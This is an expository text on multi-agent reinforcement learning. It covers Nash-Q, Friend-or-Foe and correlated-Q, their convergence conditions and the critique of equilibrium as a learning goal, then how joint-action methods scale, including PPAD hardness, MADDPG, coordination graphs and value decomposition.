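Minimax-Q takes no account of what agent 2 wants, which is reasonable only when agent 2 wants agent 1 to lose. Hu and Wellman (1998), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended Littman's approach to general-sum games, in which interests may conflict, coincide or do some of each. Their algorithm, later called Nash-Q, predicts that the agents will play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in the next state. To find one, an agent needs the other agents' payoffs, so it keeps a table for everybody and updates all of them at each step. Writing **a** for the joint action, agent i carries out this update for every agent j, including itself:

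Q_j(s, **a**) ← (1 − α) Q_j(s, **a**) + α [ r_j + γ Nash_j(s') ]

Nash_j(s') = Σ_**a** π_1(a_1) ⋯ π_n(a_n) Q_j(s', **a**)

The strategies π_1, ..., π_n form a Nash equilibrium of the stage game that all n tables define in s', and Nash_j(s') is agent j's expected payoff in that equilibrium.

The update contains r_j, so agent i must see every agent's reward at every step. In Hu's thesis outline, *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* (1998), a learning agent keeps one table for itself and one for the other agent, and it updates both after observing the state, both actions and both rewards. "Incomplete information" means that the agents do not know each other's payoff functions in advance, but they still see the payoffs one sample at a time.

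In the example, agent 1's copy of agent 2's table shows that left is worth more to agent 2 in both rows, 4 against 1 and 3 against 2. So agent 1 expects left, picks the top row and values the state at 2. Seeing agent 2's rewards lets agent 1 predict left before agent 2 has played it, whereas a belief-based learner would arrive at 2 only after agent 2 had visited the state many times and shown its preference.

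This prediction depends on agent 2 acting on the values that agent 1 has attributed to it. According to lecture slides by Hanna, this whole family of methods assumes that every agent is rational with respect to its own current action values. If agent 2 is exploring or learning by another method, the Nash value can be wrong. For example, if agent 2 plays each column half the time, agent 1 averages only 1 from the top row, when the bottom row would have averaged 3.

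The agents must also learn the same tables. Zehfroosh and Tanner (2020) explain in *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* that the players in their variant of Nash-Q have identical estimates because they all run the same algorithm and see the same actions and rewards. Agents that started from different tables or used different learning rates would have different estimates of the game for a while.

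### When Nash-Q converges

A small change in the table changes a maximum or a minimax value only a little, but it can change a Nash value a lot. Suppose agent 1's payoffs are the same as in the example, but agent 2's estimate is 3 for the left column and 2.9 for the right, in both rows. Agent 2 prefers left, and the state is worth 2 to agent 1. If later updates raise 2.9 to 3.1, agent 2 prefers right, agent 1's best response is the bottom row, and the state is worth 5 to agent 1. The convergence argument for one agent requires every round of updates to shrink the error, but here a change of 0.2 in agent 2's table changes agent 1's state value by 3, which is fifteen times as much.

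Hu and Wellman proved convergence by excluding such games. Besides the usual conditions on learning rates and exploration, their theorem, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises it, requires one of two things:

- Every stage game that comes up during learning has a global optimum, a joint action that gives every agent its highest payoff, and the agents use its payoffs in their updates.
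- Every stage game that comes up during learning has a saddle point, and the agents use its payoffs in their updates. A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium at which no agent loses if the others depart from it.

The stage game in the example meets neither requirement, though it has a single, easily found equilibrium in which agent 1 plays top and agent 2 plays left. This equilibrium is not a global optimum, because agent 1 receives 2 there and would receive 5 in the opposite corner. It is not a saddle point either, because agent 1's payoff would drop to 0 if agent 2 moved to the right column.

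A game may also contain both kinds of equilibrium, with different values:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Top and left is a global optimum worth 5 to each agent. Bottom and right is a saddle point worth 2 to each, since either agent would get 3 if the other moved away. If the updates used 5 at one moment and 2 at the next, the estimates would not settle, so the agents must use the same kind of equilibrium throughout. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) states this condition for every state and every moment of learning. The first version of the theorem led to a dispute over its wording. According to Shoham and colleagues, Michael Bowling, Littman, and Hu and Wellman themselves settled it in later papers.

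The condition applies to the intermediate tables as well as to the true game. Because these tables depend on the starting values and on chance, even someone who knew all the rules of the game could not easily tell whether learning would pass through a stage game that violates the condition.

### Friends and foes

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, turned the two halves of the condition into two separate algorithms. For two players they are

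Friend-Q: V_1(s) = max_a_1,a_2 Q_1(s, a_1, a_2)

Foe-Q: V_1(s) = max_π min_a_2 Σ_a_1 π(a_1) Q_1(s, a_1, a_2)

Foe-Q values a state exactly as minimax-Q does, and Friend-Q simply takes the largest entry. Both use only agent 1's own table.

If the stage game has a global optimum, agent 1's Nash payoff there is by definition the largest number in its own table, so Friend-Q can compute it without the other agents' tables. At a saddle point worth v to agent 1, the other agents' strategies hold agent 1 to at most v, and its own strategy earns at least v even if the others deviate. The most agent 1 can guarantee itself is therefore v, so v is the minimax value, which Foe-Q can also compute from agent 1's table alone.

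So in the games for which Hu and Wellman's theorem guarantees success, an agent can calculate its own Nash value without the other agents' rewards, as long as it knows which kind of game it is in. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) uses a different proof to reach the related conclusion that, under the same kind of assumption, values converge even if the agent skips the equilibrium calculation.

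Friend-Q and Foe-Q converge in every game because the maximum and the minimax value are both stable, but the values they learn may lead to poor choices. In the first example, a Friend-Q agent expects 5 and plays the bottom row, but receives 1 because agent 2 plays left. A Foe-Q agent mixes its rows and receives 5/3 on average. An agent that foresaw agent 2's choice would play the top row and receive 2.

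Even when agents cooperate, correct values may not be enough for good play. Friend-Q correctly values the coordination game at 10, but like Claus and Boutilier's Optimistic Boltzmann rule, it gives the agents no way to settle on one of two equally good outcomes together. Zehfroosh and Tanner credit Wang and Sandholm's Optimal Adaptive Learning (2002) as the first algorithm that provably reaches an equilibrium policy when all agents share one reward.

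### Two grid games

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, used two games on a nine-cell grid to test how much the condition on stage games matters in practice. As Zehfroosh and Tanner describe them, two agents start in the bottom corners and move one cell at a time, and the game ends when either reaches its goal. If both try to enter the same cell, they bounce back, unless that cell is the goal. In the first game, each agent has its own goal. In the second, they share a goal in the middle of the top row, and a move straight up from either starting corner succeeds only half the time.

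The first game has many equilibria because several pairs of routes avoid a collision. All of these equilibria give both agents the best possible result, so the game has only one set of equilibrium Q-values.

The second game resembles Chicken. The sure way forward is through the bottom middle cell, which only one agent can enter. With the reward of 1 and discount factor of 0.8 that Zehfroosh and Tanner use, the agent that takes the middle arrives on its third move and expects 0.64. The other has to go straight up, which may fail. It arrives at the same time if its first attempt succeeds and otherwise loses the race, so it expects 0.32. Each agent prefers the equilibrium in which it takes the middle, and neither equilibrium is a global optimum or a saddle point. Hu and Wellman count three different sets of equilibrium Q-values. The third would come from an equilibrium in which both agents randomise,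 as in Chicken.

During learning, stage games in both environments violated the theorem's condition. Nash-Q still converged every time in the first game but sometimes failed in the second, where Zehfroosh and Tanner give the success rate as 79%. They also say that their 50 runs per game match the original experiment. Since 79% of 50 is not a whole number, the figure must combine several sets of runs.

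The condition is thus sufficient but not necessary for convergence. In these two small grid games, Nash-Q did well when all the equilibria had the same values and had trouble when they did not, but two games are too few to establish a general rule.

Hu and Wellman also compared Nash-Q with single-agent Q-learning. Agents were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q. When at least one agent used it, both did better than when neither did. An agent using single-agent Q-learning could therefore benefit from the extra information the other agent used.

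Zehfroosh and Tanner later tested a more cautious version on the same two games. It starts every value at the highest possible level, waits until a joint action has occurred 50 times in a state before considering a change, and only lowers its estimates. It reached an equilibrium in all 50 runs of both games, after an average of 445,640 steps in the first and 485,460 in the second. Their proof still requires the stage games to have a global optimum or a saddle point, so it does not cover the experimental result in the second game.

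### Which equilibrium?

Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver stays and the other leaves, and each agent prefers the one in which it stays. If each agent values the state using the equilibrium it prefers, both will expect 7, even though both have seen every action and every reward. They would also expect 7 if they took the largest entry in their tables. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, such disagreements can make the estimates diverge.

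More data does not help, since agents with perfect tables may still choose different equilibria. They need a common rule for selecting one. Hu and Wellman acknowledged in 1998 that other learning techniques have to supplement their algorithm when a game has several equilibria.

Amy Greenwald, Keith Hall and Roberto Serrano proposed correlated-Q in 2002. It replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated one, a distribution σ over joint actions that no agent wants to disobey after hearing its own part:

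V_i(s) = Σ_**a** σ(**a**) Q_i(s, **a**)

An agent can find a correlated equilibrium by linear programming, which is much easier than finding a Nash equilibrium. A game usually has many correlated equilibria, so the agents still need a rule for choosing one. Greenwald and colleagues suggested several, such as choosing the equilibrium with the largest total payoff.

In Chicken, this rule gives a single solution. Suppose the signal tells both drivers to leave with probability x, only the first to stay with probability y, and only the second to stay with probability y. A driver told to leave expects the other to leave with weight x and to stay with weight y. Obeying is worth 6x + 2y and disobeying 7x, so the driver obeys as long as x is at most 2y. Under this condition, the total payoff is largest at x = 1/2 and y = 1/4, where each driver expects 5.25, compared with about 4.67 when they randomise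 separately.

Agent 1 has to know agent 2's payoffs to check that agent 2 will obey, so correlated-Q requires the same observations as Nash-Q. It also requires a shared signal, both when the agents calculate and when they act. The signal makes no difference in the first example because agent 2 prefers the left column whatever agent 1 does. Agent 2 would disobey any advice to play right, so the state is again worth 2 to agent 1.

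Problems can remain even when agents agree on one equilibrium. Zehfroosh and Tanner cite a result by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman showing that methods that repeatedly update state values can fail to find any equilibrium, Nash or correlated, in which strategies depend only on the current state. This can happen even when an agent knows the rules of the game exactly, so more observation cannot fix it.

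### Is equilibrium the right target?

In May 2003 Shoham and colleagues criticized this line of work. They accepted the results for games with opposed interests or a shared reward, but thought it was a mistake to extend the approach to the games in between. Nash-Q is meant for all general-sum games, but its convergence theorem covers only games that strongly resemble the two cases already solved. They found it hard to think of natural games outside those two cases that the theorem would cover.

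Their deeper objection was to the Nash equilibrium itself. A minimax strategy guarantees an agent a minimum payoff whatever the others do, but an equilibrium strategy is a good choice only if the others play their parts. The theory does not explain why they should while everyone is still learning. If there are several equilibria, the agents need what Shoham and colleagues call an oracle to coordinate their choices, and the paper questions why agents with an oracle would use learning to coordinate at all. Even a unique equilibrium of each stage game may have little relevance, because the agents are playing one long game, not a series of separate ones.

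Chicken illustrates that last point. A driver that estimates the other's habits and plays a best response will leave whenever it thinks the other stays more than a third of the time. The other driver therefore does best by staying every time. The learner soon starts leaving every round, and from then on it receives 2 per round while its opponent receives 7. Because this outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, a researcher who measures success by convergence to equilibrium would count it as a success for both, even though one driver has in effect trained the other. As Shoham and colleagues put it, learning and teaching are inseparable when several agents adapt at once.

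They asked, "If (e.g.,) Nash-Q is the answer, what is the question?" and offered four possibilities. A researcher might want to describe how people learn in games. A designer who controls all the agents might want a learning procedure that leads them to a good joint policy, and equilibrium is then irrelevant because no agent is free to deviate. A game theorist might treat the learning rules themselves as strategies and ask which combinations of rules are in equilibrium. An engineer might ask how one agent should learn, given the class of opponents it is likely to meet.

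Shoham and colleagues preferred the engineer's question and thought that Nash-Q answered none of the four. Minimax-Q fits the engineer's question, but only when the agents' interests are opposed. Shoham's group cited the Trading Agent Competition, in which programs trade with each other in linked markets, as evidence that equilibrium calculations matter little in practice. The entrants predicted future prices instead of calculating equilibria.

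Hu and Wellman's experiments, published in full that November, weaken the complaint that the convergence condition is too restrictive, since Nash-Q converged reliably in a game that violated the condition. They do not address the objection that equilibrium is the wrong goal.

Moshe Tennenholtz had already begun work on the game theorist's question, looking for learning rules that no agent gains by abandoning while the others keep theirs. This approach still uses equilibrium as the standard, but applies it to the choice of algorithm instead of the actions in each state. The equilibrium covers the whole course of learning, so it avoids the objection about separate stage games. A driver that always stays would count as a deviation, which the other agents' rules have to make unprofitable.

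In some cases, the designer does want the equilibrium itself. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) study programs that learn a two-player zero-sum game by playing against themselves. The designer controls both sides during training and wants a strategy that will hold up against new opponents. An equilibrium strategy provides that guarantee in zero-sum games, but in general-sum games it guarantees nothing against an opponent that plays something else.

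In 2007 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a revised version of the critique with responses from other researchers, in a special issue edited by Rakesh Vohra and Nash-Q's co-author Michael Wellman. Tuomas Sandholm accepted that solving a game directly is often more efficient than learning when its rules are known, but saw a role for learning when they are unknown. Peter Stone objected that many problems with several learning agents are too complex to frame usefully in game-theoretic terms. A later tutorial by Albrecht and Stone sorts learning algorithms by their assumptions, goals and performance criteria, which is close to what the critics had asked for.

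## How the joint-action table grows with the number of agents

Littman and Hu and Wellman tested their methods on games with two agents, where a table of joint-action values is small. If each of n agents has A actions, every state has A^n joint actions, and one table has

S × A^n

entries. Nash-Q keeps a table for every agent, so each learner stores n × S × A^n numbers. *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences* (2019), which adapts Nash-Q to agents that care about risk as well as average reward, notes that this storage grows in proportion to the number of states but exponentially with the number of players. Doubling the number of states doubles the table, but doubling the number of agents squares the number of joint actions.

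The number of states usually grows as well. The state of a warehouse is a list of where every robot is, so if each agent has K local states, S is K^n and the table has (K × A)^n entries. With five actions and ten local states per agent, the sizes are:

| Agents | Joint actions in each state | Entries in one joint-action table | Entries with the full state but only the agent's own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
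| 2 | 25 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 312.5 million | 500,000 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 9.8 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^10 |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10^13 | 9.5 × 10^33 | 5 × 10^20 |

The last column describes an independent learner that observes every agent's local state. Ignoring the other agents' actions makes its table much smaller, but with ten agents it still has 50 billion entries. An agent that observes only its own local state and action needs 50 entries, however many agents there are. To avoid exponential growth, an agent therefore has to ignore most of the joint state as well as the other agents' actions.

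### Storing the table and filling it

At four bytes per entry, the ten-agent table takes up about 390 petabytes. Each Nash-Q learner keeps ten such tables, so it needs ten times that. A program can save memory by creating an entry only when play first reaches it, but the agents still need just as much experience, because they can't learn the value of a joint action from a table until they have tried it.

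At a million updates a second, visiting each of the 9.8 × 10^16 entries once would take about 3,100 years. One visit is not enough if rewards or transitions are random. The cautious version of Nash-Q that Zehfroosh and Tanner tested on the grid games attempts to change a value only after 50 visits, and visiting every entry that often would take about 155,000 years.

These figures are optimistic, since they assume that no step repeats an entry before the agents have covered all the others. If ten agents choose at random in a single state, they need about 163 million rounds to try all 9,765,625 joint actions, because nearly every late round repeats one they have already tried. Some joint actions almost disappear once the agents start to favour particular actions. If each agent takes its preferred action 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the five at random, a given joint action in which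 all ten depart from their preferences comes up about once in 10^17 rounds. In the penalty and climbing games, the agents can reach the best outcome only by switching together in this way.

Extra agents can speed up learning when they explore separate copies of the same single-agent environment, a setting that *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) contrasts with Markov games. Ten such learners collect ten times as much data about one table as a single learner would. In a Markov game, ten agents together produce one joint action per step, and each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions to try.

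### Solving the stage game at every step

Friend-Q values the next state by finding the largest joint-action value there. At a billion comparisons a second, reading through 9,765,625 entries takes about a hundredth of a second, so the learner can make a hundred updates a second instead of a million. A program can avoid most of this work by remembering the best joint action in each state and searching again only when its value falls. Belief-based learners have no such shortcut in general. For each of its own five actions, a learner has to average over the 1,953,125 combinations that the other nine agents might play, and the weights change with its beliefs.

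With ten agents, the linear program in correlated-Q has a separate unknown probability for each of the 9,765,625 joint actions.

Nash-Q has a harder problem, even with two agents, because its updates require a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, but his proof gives no quick way to find one. When two players' rewards are opposed, linear programming finds one quickly, as in minimax-Q. For other games, *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* recounts how Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that the task is PPAD-complete with three or more players. Chen and Deng soon extended the result to two.

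PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. A problem belongs to PPAD if it can be translated efficiently into a search for a dead end in a certain kind of building. Every room has at most one entrance and at most one exit, all doors open one way, and you start in a room with an exit but no entrance. You can never return to a room you have visited, since its only entrance is the one you used the first time. The building is finite, so if you keep walking you must eventually reach a dead end. But a short description can define a building with an astronomical number of rooms, and nobody knows a method that always finds a dead end without an exponentially long search. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

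Computer scientists use this class instead of NP-completeness because a Nash equilibrium always exists, whereas the difficulty of NP-complete problems comes from the possibility that no solution exists. Finding a particular equilibrium, such as the one with the largest total payoff, is NP-complete, so Nash-Q's agents need a lot of computation if they choose among equilibria by largest total payoff.

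PPAD-completeness describes the worst case, and the belief that these problems are hard rests on decades of failed attempts to solve them quickly, not on a proof. Agents can easily solve a stage game with two players and a handful of actions. Lemke–Howson, a standard two-player algorithm, is efficient in practice, although its worst-case running time is exponential. But Nash-Q has to solve a stage game at every step, so a million learning steps require a million solutions, and in the risk-sensitive version these equilibrium calculations take up most of the running time. Finding an approximate equilibrium is also PPAD-complete when the permitted error is inversely proportional to a power of the game's size.

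These results give the difficulty relative to the size of the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Even a fast algorithm would have to read n × A^n payoffs. The method in *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* needs less computation than Nash-Q because it skips the equilibrium calculation, but its worst-case running time still grows with the size of the tables.

### Sending actions and rewards to everyone

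The amount of communication grows much more slowly than the joint-action table. If every agent sends its action and reward to every other agent, each step takes n(n − 1) messages, which is 90 for ten agents and 999,000 for a thousand. With five possible actions, an action fits in three bits and a reward in 32 bits, so ten agents exchange about 400 bytes per step. If each message can reach every agent, n messages are enough. In a simulator, the information is already in one place, so sharing it adds almost no overhead.

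Outside a simulator, the difficulty is more often getting data on other agents than handling the amount of it. Hong, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems*, consider it unlikely that an agent in a practical setting will have access to the others' actions or rewards. Their agent learns to predict another agent's next move from images of the game and uses features of that prediction to estimate the values of its own actions. During training, it still needs to see the other agent's real actions to correct its predictions.

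### Replacing the table with a neural network

Practitioners usually avoid tables for large problems. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one value per action. The network shares its weights across states, so it does not need separate storage for each one.

Applying this design directly to joint actions removes only the growth caused by the states. The network still needs one output for each joint action, which means 9,765,625 outputs for ten agents. If its last hidden layer has 64 units, the connections to the outputs alone have 625 million weights. Hong and colleagues rejected the approach because it leads to "an explosion of the number of parameters".

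A better design supplies the joint action as an input. Ten agents with five actions each need 50 input numbers, and connecting these to 64 units takes 3,200 weights. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) uses this design in its method, MADDPG. Each agent has a critic network, which estimates the agent's value from everyone's actions and information about the state, and a policy network, which chooses actions from the agent's own observations. The critic's input grows only linearly with the number of agents, so storage is no longer a serious obstacle.

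A network of this kind gives one value at a time, however. To find the largest value in the next state, a program would have to run it once for each of the 9,765,625 joint actions or use a search that might miss the best one. MADDPG avoids the search by asking each agent's policy what it would do next and putting those actions into the critic:

y = r_i + γ Q_i(x', a_1', ..., a_n')

Here x' is the information about the next state and a_j' is the action that agent j's policy picks there. Agent i therefore needs the other agents' policies and observations as well as their past actions. Lowe and colleagues also let agents estimate each other's policies from observed behaviour, which worked as well as knowing the true policies on a task with one speaker and one listener. Without the search, each policy improves only through small changes to its own agent's actions, given what the others do. The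 group can then settle where no agent gains by changing its own actions alone, like the learners stuck at (b, b) in the climbing game.

The agents still need enough data. A network can estimate the value of a joint action it has never seen from similar ones, which helps when similar joint actions have similar values. If only one combination earns a reward, trying the others doesn't help locate it. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that networks reduce storage, but that exploring joint actions and learning to coordinate can still take substantial data and computation, depending on the problem and the algorithm.

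In one of Lowe and colleagues' tasks, agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding, and MADDPG's advantage was smaller with six agents than with three. With three agents, MADDPG had 44% fewer collisions than a similar method whose critics received only their own agent's actions and observations, and its agents ended up slightly closer to the landmarks. With six agents, it had 14% fewer collisions and the distances were almost identical. Two group sizes with three training runs each do not establish a trend, but the results give no sign that giving critics all the agents' actions becomes more useful as agents are added.

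### When almost every sample is uninformative

Policy-gradient methods use neither the table nor the maximum. An agent stores the probability of each of its actions, plays, and then uses the rewards to estimate the gradient, the direction in which shifting these probabilities should increase its reward. It then shifts them in that direction. Lowe and colleagues calculated how often a gradient estimate from a single round is useful in a simple game. Each of n agents chooses 0 or 1, at first with equal probability, and the team receives 1 if all the agents choose 1 and nothing otherwise.

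The estimate multiplies the reward by a term that depends on the agent's own choice. If anyone chose 0, the reward is 0 and so is the estimate, and nobody learns anything. If everyone chose 1, the estimate correctly tells each agent to choose 1 more often. The chance of a useful round is therefore

0.5^n

which is one in four for two agents, one in 1,024 for ten and about one in a million for twenty. (The proposition itself pays the team whenever all the choices agree, 0s as well as 1s. In that version the true gradient is zero at the start, because the two ways of agreeing are equally good and pull in opposite directions. The proof uses the version above.)

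Larger batches postpone the problem. Lowe and colleagues collected 1,024 episodes before each update. In the simple game, a batch of 1,024 rounds contains at least one success 63% of the time with ten agents, but only 0.1% of the time with twenty.

Watching the other agents before the first success would not help either, because the agents find the winning combination by chance whether or not they watch each other. After that, joint-action learners can record the combination's value and all repeat it, whereas an agent that sees only its own action learns that action 1 has been rewarded once and action 0 never has.

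Lowe and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial, and the exponential rate depends on the all-or-nothing reward. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) starts from a milder estimate, in which the variance of an agent's gradient is roughly a fixed amount from its own exploration plus a fixed amount from that of each of the other n − 1 agents. Keeping the error constant then requires the batch to grow in proportion to the number of agents rather than exponentially. Going from ten agents to 1,500 would take about 170 times as much data when the other agents' noise dominates.

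Yang and Liu reduce this noise by using a mathematical model of a well-run system, which engineers often already have. In a data centre, for example, the model might describe evenly loaded servers. Each agent receives a signal showing whether its action moved the part of the system it affects towards that ideal. This signal hardly depends on what distant agents did. On job scheduling and power supply tasks, training converged within 10 episodes on average at every size up to 1,500 agents. The method requires a suitable model, and its guarantees depend on the assumption that moving towards the model's ideal always improves the true objective.

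### How many agents recent methods handle

Work from 2025 and 2026 covers systems of two to 10,000 agents, and the number depends largely on how much of the joint action a method tries to represent. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) used recorded data to train a method that controlled 10,000 agents in a simulated battle. The method trained on samples of 100 agents, and doubling the sample to 200 made no significant difference. Mean-field methods treat agents as interchangeable and track only the proportion taking each action, so they do not work when it matters which agent did what. For one agent facing nine others with five actions each, this reduces 1,953,125 combinations to 715 possible counts.

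*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) used the same two trained policies, one for each type of building, in systems of 7 to 1,000 agents. Training took 27 minutes on an ordinary 16-core processor because the computation required did not depend on the number of agents. The method relies on each agent's state evolving separately from the others'. According to the paper, methods with centralised training are usually limited to a few dozen agents. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also builds on a single-agent learner, includes an experiment with groups of 2 to 128 agents moving to targets on a grid.

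Methods that generate the whole joint action at once have handled smaller groups. In *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025), a network learned to reproduce the joint movements of up to 40 agents from 50 recorded examples. The recorded agents already covered the landmarks, so the network did not have to discover a good joint action itself. *Flowing Faster to Coordinate* (2026) reports results for a related method with 10 and 20 agents.

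Methods that calculate equilibria are still confined to very small groups. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a neural version of Nash-Q for two players. A network replaces the table, but the program still has to solve a stage game for the next state to compute each target. *DNQ* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2026) covers up to four agents in a repeated auction where everyone bids at the same time from a limited budget. One version of its network predicted every agent's payoff for every combination of bids. This takes 3,993 numbers per state with three agents and 11 possible bids, and 262,144 with four agents and 16 bids. The program then searched these payoffs for equilibria in which no agent randomises, and could not train the agents in states without one.

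A pairwise version treated the auction as a set of two-player contests, solved each separately and averaged the resulting strategies. It needs only 363 and 1,536 numbers in the same two cases. With three agents, the full version predicted payoffs more accurately, but the pairwise version trained much faster and its agents spent a similar share of their budgets. Xie and colleagues found the full version impractical as the game grew. Their network learned only the immediate reward of each bid, which is easier than learning long-run values. None of their four measures shows how close the averaged strategies come to an equilibrium of the whole auction.

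## 2001–2021: building the joint value from smaller parts

The pairwise method of Xie and colleagues kept its auction tables small by not storing a payoff for every combination of all the bidders' bids. Since 2001, researchers have applied the same idea to teams by writing the joint-action value as a sum, or another simple function, of pieces that each depend on the actions of one or two agents. Seven agents with six actions each have 279,936 joint actions. Tables for every pair of agents need 756 numbers in total, and tables for each agent's own actions need 42.

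The methods differ in which actions the learner must see during training and in what an agent needs when it acts:

| Method | Form of the joint value | Actions used in training | Needed for acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination graphs | Sum of values for linked pairs | Those of each linked pair | Messages from linked agents |
| VDN | Sum of one value per agent | Everyone's | Own observations |
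| QMIX, QTRAN, QPLEX | Less restricted combination of one value per agent | Everyone's | Own observations |
| MADDPG | Network that takes all actions as input | Everyone's | Own observations |
| Mean-field Q-learning | Value of the agent's own action and its neighbours' average action | The neighbours' average | The state and the neighbours' latest average |
| Subsampled mean-field | The same, for a few sampled agents | Those of the sampled agents | The states of a few sampled agents |

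Except for MADDPG and mean-field Q-learning, these methods assume a team that wants to maximise one total reward.

### Four agents in a chain

Guestrin, Koller and Parr (2001), in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, represent a team as a coordination graph. Each agent is a node, and a link joins two agents that have to coordinate their actions directly. *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) uses the example of a four-agent chain, with links between agents 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. The joint-action value is then the sum of three pair values, Q_12 + Q_23 + Q_34.

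Suppose each agent chooses A or B, and the three pair tables in the current state are:

| Actions of the pair | Agents 1 and 2 | Agents 2 and 3 | Agents 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B, A | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| B, B | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The largest entries add up to 16, but no joint action earns that, because agent 2 would have to play A with agent 1 and B with agent 3. Variable elimination finds the true maximum by removing one agent at a time:

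1. Agent 1 works out its best reply to each action of agent 2. Against A it plays A, worth 5, and against B it plays B, worth 3. It sends these two values to agent 2.
2. Agent 2 adds them to its table with agent 3. If agent 3 plays A, agent 2 gets 0 + 5 = 5 from A and 6 + 3 = 9 from B, so it would choose B. If agent 3 plays B, it gets 7 from A and 4 from B, so it would choose A. It sends 9 and 7 to agent 3.
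3. Agent 3 does the same for agent 4. If agent 4 plays A, agent 3's best reply is B, for a total of 5 + 7 = 12. If agent 4 plays B, its best reply is A, for a total of 4 + 9 = 13.
4. Agent 4 chooses B, since 13 is more than 12.

The agents then choose in turn, from agent 4 back to agent 1. Agent 4 announces B, so agent 3 plays A, agent 2 plays B and agent 1 plays B. The total is 3 + 6 + 4 = 13. Agent 1 exchanges messages only with agent 2, yet it gives up the 5 in its own table because of payoffs between agents it has no link to.

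With ten agents and five actions, a chain needs nine eliminations of 25 sums each. A full search would compare 9,765,625 joint actions.

### How the cost depends on the graph

If agents 1 and 4 also had a link, the chain would become a ring. Agent 1's best reply would then depend on both agent 2 and agent 4, so it would have to pass on a value for each combination of their actions. This creates a new link between agents 2 and 4. In general, an agent that drops out passes on a table covering all the agents it still has links to. The cost grows exponentially with the number of those agents, and the largest such number determines the cost of the whole calculation. For ten agents with five actions each:

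| Graph | Most links an agent has when it drops out | Largest table passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 5 |
| Ring | 2 | 25 |
| Star, outer agents drop out first | 1 | 5 |
| Star, central agent drops out first | 9 | 1,953,125 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 9 | 1,953,125 |

The order in which agents are removed affects the computation time but not the answer. Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, note that finding the best order is NP-complete, but that removing the agent with the fewest links first is a good rule of thumb. If every agent is linked to every other, no order saves time.

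Max-plus is an approximate method used to choose joint actions on dense graphs. Each agent repeatedly sends each neighbour a message with one number for each of the neighbour's actions, estimating the best payoff that action could help produce. With five actions, each message has five numbers, however many links the graph has. The messages settle on the exact answer if the graph has no loops, but may never settle if it does. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops a closely related method after ten rounds and blends each new message with the previous one to reduce oscillations. In its tests with up to ten agents and every pair linked, this gave nearly optimal joint actions.

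Passing messages between agents also takes time. *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (2021) considers message passing before every action impractical for most applications with limited computing power and bandwidth, so it proposes learning graphs with few links.

### Learning the pair values

Guestrin, Koller and Parr calculated values from a known model of the environment. In 2002, Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr extended coordination graphs to learning in *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*. Their version of Q-learning changes every piece of the joint value by the same amount, the error in the total. Kok and Vlassis point out that this hides each agent's individual reward. If one agent receives a reward of 5 and another receives −5, the team reward is 0, so these rewards change neither agent's piece.

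Their own method, Sparse Cooperative Q-learning, uses each agent's individual reward. One version updates a pair's value by

Q_ij(a_i, a_j) ← Q_ij(a_i, a_j) + α [ R_i/m_i + R_j/m_j + γ Q_ij(s', a_i*, a_j*) − Q_ij(a_i, a_j) ]

where m_i is the number of links agent i has, and a_i* and a_j* are the pair's parts in the best joint action for the next state. Suppose the next state is the one in the chain example, and agents 1 and 2 have just earned 1 and 4. Agent 1 has one link and agent 2 has two, so the pair is credited with 1 + 2 = 3. The best joint action has both playing B, which adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the target is 5.7. Taking the largest entry in the pair's own table would have given 7.5, which counts on agent 2 to play A when the rest of the chain needs it to play B.

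The pair's update uses two agents' actions and rewards, and the messages provide all the information it needs about the others' future play. However, the designer must supply the graph, which may omit some interactions among the agents. If a team of three earns a reward of 1 when all of them choose action 1 and 0 otherwise, no sum of pair tables gives the right values, even with all three pairs linked.

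### One value per agent

Removing every link leaves a sum of individual values:

Q_tot(s, a_1, ..., a_n) = Q_1(a_1) + ... + Q_n(a_n)

Each Q_i also depends on agent i's own history of observations and actions. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag and colleagues, 2017) introduced neural networks of this kind, known as VDN. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains that the agents maximise the sum when each maximises its own term. Ten agents with five actions each therefore compare 50 numbers in total, without exchanging messages.

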